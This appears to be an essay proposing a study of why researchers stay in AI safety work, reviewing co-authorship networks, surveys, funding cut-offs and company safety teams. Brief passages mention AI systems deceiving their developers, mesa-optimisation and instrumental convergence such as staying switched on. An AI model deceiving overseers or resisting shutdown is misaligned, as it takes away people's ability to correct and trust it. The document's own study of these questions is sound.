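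The review presents AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technologies. It also mentions researchers who build safe systems but don't share the outlook of effective altruism or rationalism, and who worry that the public associates AI safety with those movements. It doesn't give the number of these researchers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a lot of research can reasonably be called AI safety without being about superintelligence, but their search terms helped produce this result. They looked for papers on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will find a lot of work on noisy data. They left out the forums, where the community publishes much of its own work, and stopped searching in November 2023.

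A paper's topic is also a poor guide to its author's motives, since someone who fears human extinction can write about outliers without mentioning extinction. Under the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field to disasters, many of the 383 papers would not count as AI safety. A wider definition brings more outsiders into the field, which makes the community look less necessary.

### What the co-authorship network leaves out

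The co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller seems to offer firmer evidence of a separate safety community. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

That figure leaves out the 78% of the 20,690 authors who had only one paper in the sample. This share is not a reliable measure of turnover, because a student whose first safety paper came out in 2025 had no time to write a second. The study also excluded preprints, so a researcher who moved from a university to a company and stopped submitting to conferences would disappear from the data while still working in the field.

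Part of the 83.1% comes from the way the study labels people. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword and scored each author by their papers. Coauthors share the keywords of their joint paper, which makes them more likely to be placed in the same group. By definition, someone whose papers are all purely about safety can't have written one with someone whose papers are all purely about ethics.

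The researchers compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. The comparison shows that the clustering isn't due to chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between authors' labels and their joint papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the clustering that link explains.

Deleting 400 of the best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%. Before any deletions, the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the divide between the two fields. Real scientists also adapt to losses in ways a fixed network can't. For example, when eminent biologists died, newcomers moved into their subfields.

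The biggest gap in the evidence for the identity-based explanation is that Roytburg and Miller didn't measure community ties. They count two safety researchers who met at an effective altruist conference the same as two who met in a graduate seminar. Most of the pairs may have worked in the same laboratory, in which case the clustering is better evidence for institutions than for identity.

### Topics that outsiders share

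A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), covers some of the work that the network missed. It compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' concerns.

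By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. The remaining 163 included 32 that were openly hostile to it. About 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics, and about 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety.

Being "disengaged" need not be deliberate. A paper on how to classify blurred photographs, for example, has no particular reason to discuss either field's politics. The scores are also uncertain. The two researchers agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure isn't an independent check.

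The overlap in topics is more useful here, because many AI ethics researchers have no wish to join effective altruism. Both fields study interpretability, misleading benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. Ethics researchers have written about jailbreaks, and some have looked for bias inside models using autoencoders, which are related to the tools that DeepMind's interpretability team gave up. Some subjects hardly appear outside the safety papers, including mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, and what the world would look like after artificial general intelligence arrives.

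People outside the community seem to take up its practical problems, or arrive at them independently, more readily than its long-range worries. But this is only a guess about people based on their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the study of the two communities to sociologists and anthropologists, who would have to do fieldwork.

### Concern without familiarity

Severin Field asked people directly what they believed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds were academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these were some of the averages:

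| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is basic to the community's case for worry.

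A general concern about AI is therefore common among people who have read little of the community's work. This slightly supports the conviction explanation, since it suggests that people can acquire the belief elsewhere. But agreeing with a survey statement requires no commitment, and the same academics leaned slightly towards thinking that the risks are overstated. Most of those who agreed work on something else, so mild concern is not enough to make someone a safety researcher.

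Field suspects that some sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlation could also arise because worried people read more. Field gave each respondent a short article, usually a warning about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed.

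The safety researchers in the table are a weak comparison group. The survey included only ten, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their averages seem to come from seven people, because the figures for all nine statements are exact sevenths. Field didn't ask about community ties, so some of the academics may have had them and some of the safety researchers may not have.

The response rate was about 10%, and people who already cared about AI risk may have been keener to answer.

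### Company teams and a four-month stay at Meta

Companies are a natural place to look for outsiders because they can hire from the whole technology industry. Registrations for the effective altruist conference in February 2026 suggest that Anthropic has closer ties to the movement than its rivals do, though data from one conference can't show who reads the movement's forums or has friends in it.

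Meta also provides a recent case of turnover. In June 2026 its superintelligence lab hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up whose tools automatically attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses and blocked harmful behaviour while the systems ran, but about four months later they were no longer there. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Meta attributed the split to different ways of working and said it was still committed to safety.

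Virtue AI's work was close to what many safety teams do, and the company had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards agency. The team stayed at Meta for only four months, but Meta ended the arrangement, so the case is better evidence about Meta than about how attached the team was to safety research. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to an executive in the superintelligence lab, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to the head of a different research group. A clash over management could have driven out effective altruists just as quickly.

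What Virtue AI's founders and their staff are working on in October 2027 will be more informative. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, several of its best-known members soon found other safety jobs. If the Virtue AI staff do the same and turn out to have no close ties to the community, that would be good evidence that a safety team can survive a dismissal without a shared identity.

Older technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon do much of their comparable work under names like "security" or "responsible AI", which makes retention harder to define. Someone who moves from testing language models for jailbreaks to ordinary software security has left the field, though her daily work may hardly change. She also has more potential employers than a specialist in agent foundations. If outsiders at these companies leave AI safety sooner than community members elsewhere, the reason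 might be better job offers rather than weaker identity.

### Chinese researchers

A safety team in Beijing might seem the best test, because the movement's forums are in English and most of its conferences are in Britain and the United States. A researcher in China could easily spend a career studying the reliability of language models without meeting an effective altruist.

But Chinese safety research does have connections to the community. Brian Tse, who had been an affiliate of the governance group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes surveys of Chinese safety research. Roytburg and Miller list Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, along with Ben Garfinkel, who came from the same Oxford group, and Dawn Song. Ideas can spread between people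 who contribute to the same report, though contributing doesn't make anyone an effective altruist.

Chinese researchers also work under different institutions. The government regulates what chatbots may say to the public, so a company there has a legal reason to study harmful answers, whatever its staff think about extinction. If these researchers stayed in the field as long as community members in California do, regulation might explain it. A comparison would have to separate research done to comply with content rules from research on other problems, such as models that deceive their developers.

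Somebody studying safety researchers outside the community could start with the author affiliations that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded for each paper in their 2025 review. They could pick out the authors at Chinese universities and check which of them still publish on safety. The list would be short and three years old, but its age would help in measuring retention. They would still have to ask the authors about their ties to the community.

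### Government institutes

Staff at government institutes vary in their ties to the community. Paul Christiano, who went from OpenAI and his own non-profit to a US government centre, had worked closely with the community for years. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had worked with Christiano and Dario Amodei on a 2018 proposal for making AI systems debate each other. Their collaboration is evidence of a professional connection, but not that Irving identifies with either movement. A colleague who arrived from the civil service may have no connection at all, so a single retention rate for the whole institute would hide any difference between staff with ties to the community and those without.

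Cuts at a government institute could be more revealing than cuts at a company, because civil servants whose unit closes can often transfer to another department. They would then have to choose between staying in government and staying in AI safety. If people without community ties gave up secure posts to keep testing models, conviction or attachment to the work would explain it better than salary or identity. If they moved to the transport ministry instead, that would suggest that keeping a government job was important to them.

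In 2025 the UK and US governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Like dropping the effective altruist label, this is a small change if the staff keep their pay and projects. It would be a better test of what holds the field together if the governments also changed what the institutes study, because an outsider who liked the old research would then have a reason to leave even if her pay stayed the same.

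### Outsiders with the same ancestors

In the 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across hundreds of societies and found that some tended to occur together. Francis Galton objected that the societies might have copied one another or inherited their customs from a common source, in which case they were not separate evidence. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

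Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed citations from 11 papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the debate proposal, both of which Dario Amodei co-wrote. Even Field's survey of outsiders relied on the community. Its definition of artificial general intelligence came from a member of MIRI's staff, and its statements were based on interviews by Vael Gates, who founded Arkose. When a company with no effective altruists on its safety team tests its models for deception, it may be using ideas and software from people with close ties to the community, and staff who used to work for them.

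The community has also borrowed from outsiders. Another of the 11 papers, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, the year Yudkowsky founded MIRI, shows how a machine can work out what somebody wants by watching what they do. Safety researchers later took up this approach, though Ng has long been sceptical about the dangers of superintelligence. Some of what members and outsiders have in common therefore comes from ordinary machine learning rather than from either movement.

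The common origin of AI safety teams is a serious problem for the argument that the field would have arisen without the community, because ten companies with similar teams did not invent them independently. That origin matters less to whether people need the community to stay in the field. If a researcher learned all her methods from effective altruists but has no friends among them, friendship can't explain why she stayed for ten years.

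Cases where outsiders and community members work together are harder to interpret. Suppose that an outsider works for a manager who is a committed effective altruist and who fights off every attempt to cut the team. The outsider stays because she has a job, which she owes to the manager's identity. If the manager left and the company closed the team a year later, a researcher studying individuals would attribute the outsider's departure to the loss of her salary. To detect the manager's role, the researcher would need to compare whole teams, including some with no community members in charge.

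### The teams promised for December 2026

A possible test is now under way. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would each form an internal team by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they also agreed to hire an external auditor by then and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

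The companies were adding dates to an accord they had signed with President Trump in September. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If the companies recruit widely, many people without community ties could enter safety work at about the same time. A team made up mostly of former MATS participants would suggest that the community still trains most of the people with the right skills. If the team were instead security engineers and auditors who had never visited the forums, that would show that companies can staff at least this kind of work without the community.

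"This kind of work" may be narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the internal team's job as checking that the company's controls work and that someone fixes any problems. That is closer to auditing than to research. It would count as AI safety under the Engineering Conception, but even if such a team did well, that wouldn't show that outsiders would stay in other safety work, such as research on deceptive models.

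Some of the teams may not be new, either. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies already do some of what the accord asks. The companies also have only four weeks to meet the first deadline, so many will probably give existing staff a new title. People who join from outside during 2027 would make a better sample than those already on the teams on New Year's Eve.

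If outsiders leave the field sooner than members with similar job offers, while the companies are still paying, that would support the identity explanation. If outsiders stay just as long, jobs, methods and conviction would all remain possible reasons for staying.

Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could close its safety team once political interest fades. Where the outsiders on that team went next would help to separate the explanations. If they looked for safety jobs elsewhere, even at lower pay, that would be evidence for conviction or methods. If most went back to ordinary security and auditing, the institutional explanation would look stronger.

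There may be too few hires to detect subtle differences. If the six companies hire 120 people in total, half of them with community ties, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the gap between 80% and 57%, but would often miss a smaller one.

Microsoft and Amazon also provide a natural comparison group for the pledge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the September meeting but didn't sign. If safety hiring rose faster at the six signatories than at these two companies, the pledge might be the cause. But the companies chose whether to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon may build similar teams to keep up. The comparison would also measure only how many people the companies hired, not whether those people needed a community.

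Meta is probably the best place to begin, because it seems to have fewer ties to effective altruism than Anthropic does and it promised a new team two months after parting with Virtue AI. Somebody would have to ask the recruits about their ties within their first few weeks. The published commitments don't require any company to name its team's members or say how many there are.

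## A study that could separate the explanations

The people who stayed in AI safety are the easiest to find, so most of the evidence is about them. A study that began with a complete list of people and followed them all for five years would also include those who left. Every year some researchers lose a grant, break with their friends or give up a technique, and the study could pool these small losses rather than wait for another collapse on the scale of FTX.

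### Whom to follow and what to ask

The study should cover everyone who holds a safety grant, fellowship or job on one fixed date, say 1 July 2027, by which time the companies that promised the White House new safety teams may have hired some outsiders. People would stay in the study even if they left the field the next day. Public records would not be enough to identify everyone. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), mentions 52 grantees who asked for no public write-up, so funders would have to forward the invitations to take part.

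Those who leave are also less likely to answer later surveys. When MATS surveyed former participants in 2024, 72 people (46%) replied, and 78% of them were still doing alignment work. The share among everyone surveyed could be from 36%, if all those who didn't reply had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. Researchers should therefore ask each participant at the start for permission to look up their job and publications if they stop replying.

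Each year participants would report their employer, their sources of income and when these end, their community ties, how worried they are about AI, and the methods behind their recent work. Their co-authors can come from published papers. The researchers would then work out three outcomes:

- **Leaving the field:** the participant spends less than half their working time on AI safety. Two people who know nothing of the participant's ties judge this from a short job description, once under a wide definition of the field and once under a narrow one.
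- **Changing agenda:** most of the participant's safety work now belongs to a different agenda, chosen from a list fixed in advance.
- **Losing collaborators:** the share of the participant's co-authors from the past two years with whom they publish nothing in the next two.

Community ties are the hardest item to measure without leading people towards an answer, as AE Studio's survey did. It would be better to start by asking participants to name up to five people they would consult about a career decision and say how they met each one. Later, participants would see a list of groups they might feel part of, with effective altruism and rationalism mixed in among professional societies, political parties and churches. Half the participants could answer the questions about AI risk before seeing this list and half afterwards, to check whether the order affects the answers. The invitation should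 describe the study as about careers in AI research.

Some older records may help. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants to its summer 2026 programme reported on the application form which safety courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with, and for how long. They answered before selection, but they had a reason to sound committed, and taking a safety course is different from having friends in the movement.

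### An equation for leaving

The main analysis would estimate this equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁Fᵢₜ + β₂Cᵢₜ + β₃Mᵢₜ + δ₁FᵢₜCᵢₜ + δ₂FᵢₜMᵢₜ + δ₃CᵢₜMᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is 1 if person i is outside AI safety at the survey in year t, and 0 otherwise.
- αᵢ is the person effect, which covers anything about person i that stays the same, such as their education.
- γₜ is the year effect, which covers anything that affects everyone in year t, such as the release of a striking new model.
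- Fᵢₜ is 1 once a funder or employer has stopped paying person i for safety work, and 0 before that.
- Cᵢₜ is 1 once person i has lost most of the community ties they had at the start.
- Mᵢₜ is 1 once person i's main method has failed, under a definition fixed in advance.
- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the effects of losing funding, ties or a method alone.
- δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the extra effects of losing two of them together.
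- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the invented retention table from earlier, losing funding alone lowered retention by 10 points, losing community ties alone didn't change it, and losing both lowered it by 40, which gives β₁ = 0.10, β₂ = 0 and δ₁ = 0.30. The 0.30 is a joint effect, and the equation doesn't divide it between money and identity. With enough people, researchers could also split F into lost grants and closed organisations.

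The institutional explanation predicts that β₁ is above zero, the identity-based explanation predicts the same for β₂, and the method-based explanation predicts the same for β₃. The conviction explanation predicts that all three are close to zero, and that the people who were most worried about AI before a loss are the most likely to stay after it. The study has to measure worry before the loss, because losing friends might make someone less worried, and adjusting for the later level would hide part of the effect of identity.

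A loss should count only if it came before the person left, because people who leave a field often drift away from their friends in it. Even so, β₂ will be the least trustworthy of the three estimates, since people usually choose to break with a community.

Estimating the effects of several losses in one regression can also mix those effects together. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show that each coefficient can include the effects of other treatments when those effects vary between people. For example, if losing a grant hurts students more than professors, some of that difference could appear in the estimate for community ties. They propose an estimator that avoids this. A simpler check is to compare people who lost only their community ties with people who lost nothing.

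Because leaving is usually permanent, comparing the total share of people who have left can be misleading. Suppose a funder collapses in the study's third year, when 40% of its grantees and 20% of everyone else have already left. Suppose also that the collapse has no effect, and a quarter of those remaining in each group leave over the next year. The share who have left rises by 15 points among the grantees, from 40% to 55%, and by 20 points among the others, from 20% to 40%. Ordinary difference-in-differences would give the false result that losing the funder reduced leaving by 5 points. Deaner and Ku (2024), in *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff*, recommend comparing the rates at which the remaining people leave, which are both 25% here.

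That version of the analysis needs group effects instead of person effects. Everyone starts in the field and most people leave it only once, so there is no earlier record of how prone each person is to leave. Person effects are more useful for the other two outcomes because someone can change agenda or lose collaborators several times.

### Using funders' cut-offs

Even the best version of this equation compares people who may differ in unrecorded ways. A regression discontinuity based on funders' decisions could provide a second test of the effect of money. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) is a good model. It compares 561 junior scientists whose NIH proposals scored just above the funding line with 623 who scored just below it, and estimates that narrowly missing funding raised a scientist's chance of permanently dropping out of the NIH system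 within a decade by 12.6 percentage points. Some of those who dropped out may have continued with other funding, though the two groups received similar amounts from the other main federal source.

The obvious candidate in AI safety is the Long-Term Future Fund. It paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening, which implies that its managers fully considered about 650. Two of those managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explained in 2023 that one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved the application if its average was high enough. The cut-off was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9.

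A study would need every manager's score for every application, including the rejected ones, along with the cut-off on the day of the decision and a record of whether the money arrived. In mid-2023 the fund put about the bottom 40% of the grants above its cut-off on hold, so a passing score did not guarantee payment. Managers scored clear cases only roughly, but that matters little because the study would compare applications near the cut-off. It would be a bigger problem if a manager saw a friend's application at 2.4 and added a high score to lift it over the cut-off. Researchers can test for this by checking whether unusually many applications scored just above it.

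The change in the cut-off allows another comparison, because an application that scored 2.3 would have succeeded in October 2022 and failed in December. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the higher standard would have ruled out 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants. But FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released between those dates, which could also have affected retention. Applicants who scored above 3 could get money in both periods, so any change in their retention would give a rough estimate of the effect of those events.

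EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, presumably still has the scores. In August 2026, the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the fund was shutting and that, with the applicants' permission, it had passed almost all of its applications to a new platform, Lightcone Commons. Those applicants had agreed to share their applications with other funders, which is different from agreeing to take part in research. Several donors can split the cost of one project on the new platform, so future applicants may not face a single score or funding cutoff.

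Other funding already blurs the old cut-off. A rejected applicant could turn to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Manifund. The examples in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund based loosely on real borderline cases, include a book partly funded elsewhere and a weekend project by someone with a full-time job. Rejection would hardly have threatened either person's living. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the gap in retention by the gap in funding from any source, much as Ganguli did for Soviet scientists:

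effect of funding = (share staying, just above − share staying, just below) ÷ (share funded, just above − share funded, just below)

If 90% of people just above the line had funding for safety work and 60% of those just below it did, a 6-point gap in retention would imply an effect of 6 ÷ 0.30, or 20 points.

The fund alone is probably too small for this, so several funders would have to pool their records. Many of the fund's grants were for biosecurity, travel or equipment. Suppose that 80 of the 650 applications were for a salary in AI safety and scored close to the line, with 40 on each side. A comparison of that size could reliably detect only a retention gap of about 28 points or more. If the share of applicants who got funding differed by 30 points between the two sides, retention could differ that much only if almost everyone without funding left. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants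 since 2017. Using all of them might bring the groups to 100 each, but funding would still have to raise retention by about 60 points for the study to detect the effect reliably.

MATS has a bigger pool and a numerical score, but applicants just above the cut-off for its final stage had almost no better chance of a place than those just below it. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications for summer 2026, of which 804 reached the final stage, most of them by scoring high enough. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had got through in the normal way. It would be better to compare the last applicants to receive one of the 126 offers with the first of the 63 on the waiting list.

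### How many people the study needs

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, so 80% is a reasonable guess for people who lose nothing. Suppose that retention after a loss is 65%. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.65 and p̄ is their average, 0.725. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The required sample is about 138 people per group.

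This assumes that each person decides independently, but teammates share a manager and often leave together. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' outcomes, the study needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many people, or about 235 per group (30 teams). The correction applies in full when whole teams lose support at once, and much less to independent researchers who lose grants one at a time.

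No single event has affected that many people. FTX's Future Fund had made 76 AI grants by June 2022, the Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff at its peak, and eight people reported DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders. This is the main reason to follow the whole field. If 1,000 people took part and about 850 of them lost nothing, the comparison group would be large enough that the study would need only about 85 people with a given loss, or 150 with the correction for teams.

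If 80 participants a year lost their funding against their will, the study would have enough cases in about two years. If only 20 a year broke with the community and kept their pay, it would take seven or eight years, longer than the study would run. It would be even harder to find enough people whose methods failed, because 150 people would mean about 19 teams the size of DeepMind's. Joint losses would also be hard to study, because few people lose both their funding and their friends. Detecting the 30-point joint effect in the invented table would take about 52 people in each of its four cells, before any correction for teams.

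### Keeping the answers private

Removing names would not protect the participants. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI agents on 24 partly redacted interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and linked six of the interviews to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, conclude more broadly that pseudonyms no longer offer much protection online. In a field this small, two employers and a date may be enough to identify someone.

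An institution outside AI safety should hold the data. Other researchers could send it their code and get back only summary tables, with no figures for groups smaller than ten. The institution should never share free-text answers. Funders must not see individual records, or a grantee who has drifted away from effective altruism may hide this when answering the survey, for fear of losing the next grant. These rules would make the results harder for outsiders to check, so a second team should repeat the analysis at the institution.

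### Predictions before the results

Before the first survey, an advocate of each explanation should publish a prediction of retention one, three and five years after each kind of loss. The later dates matter because savings can delay a departure, and because the effect of late NIH grants on university employment disappeared after two years. The advocates should also agree on what counts as a lost tie or a failed method, and say which results would change their minds.

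Their figures would determine whether the study is worth running at its planned size. If an advocate of the institutional explanation expects 65% of people who lose a grant to stay, a few hundred participants would be enough to test that prediction. An advocate who expects 75% to stay, because most will find another funder, is making a more plausible prediction, but distinguishing it from 80% would take about 1,100 people in each group, roughly as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. That advocate might predict a larger drop among people who still have no income from safety work a year after losing the grant. But some of them will have stopped looking because they already wanted to leave, so the survey should also record how many jobs and grants they applied for.
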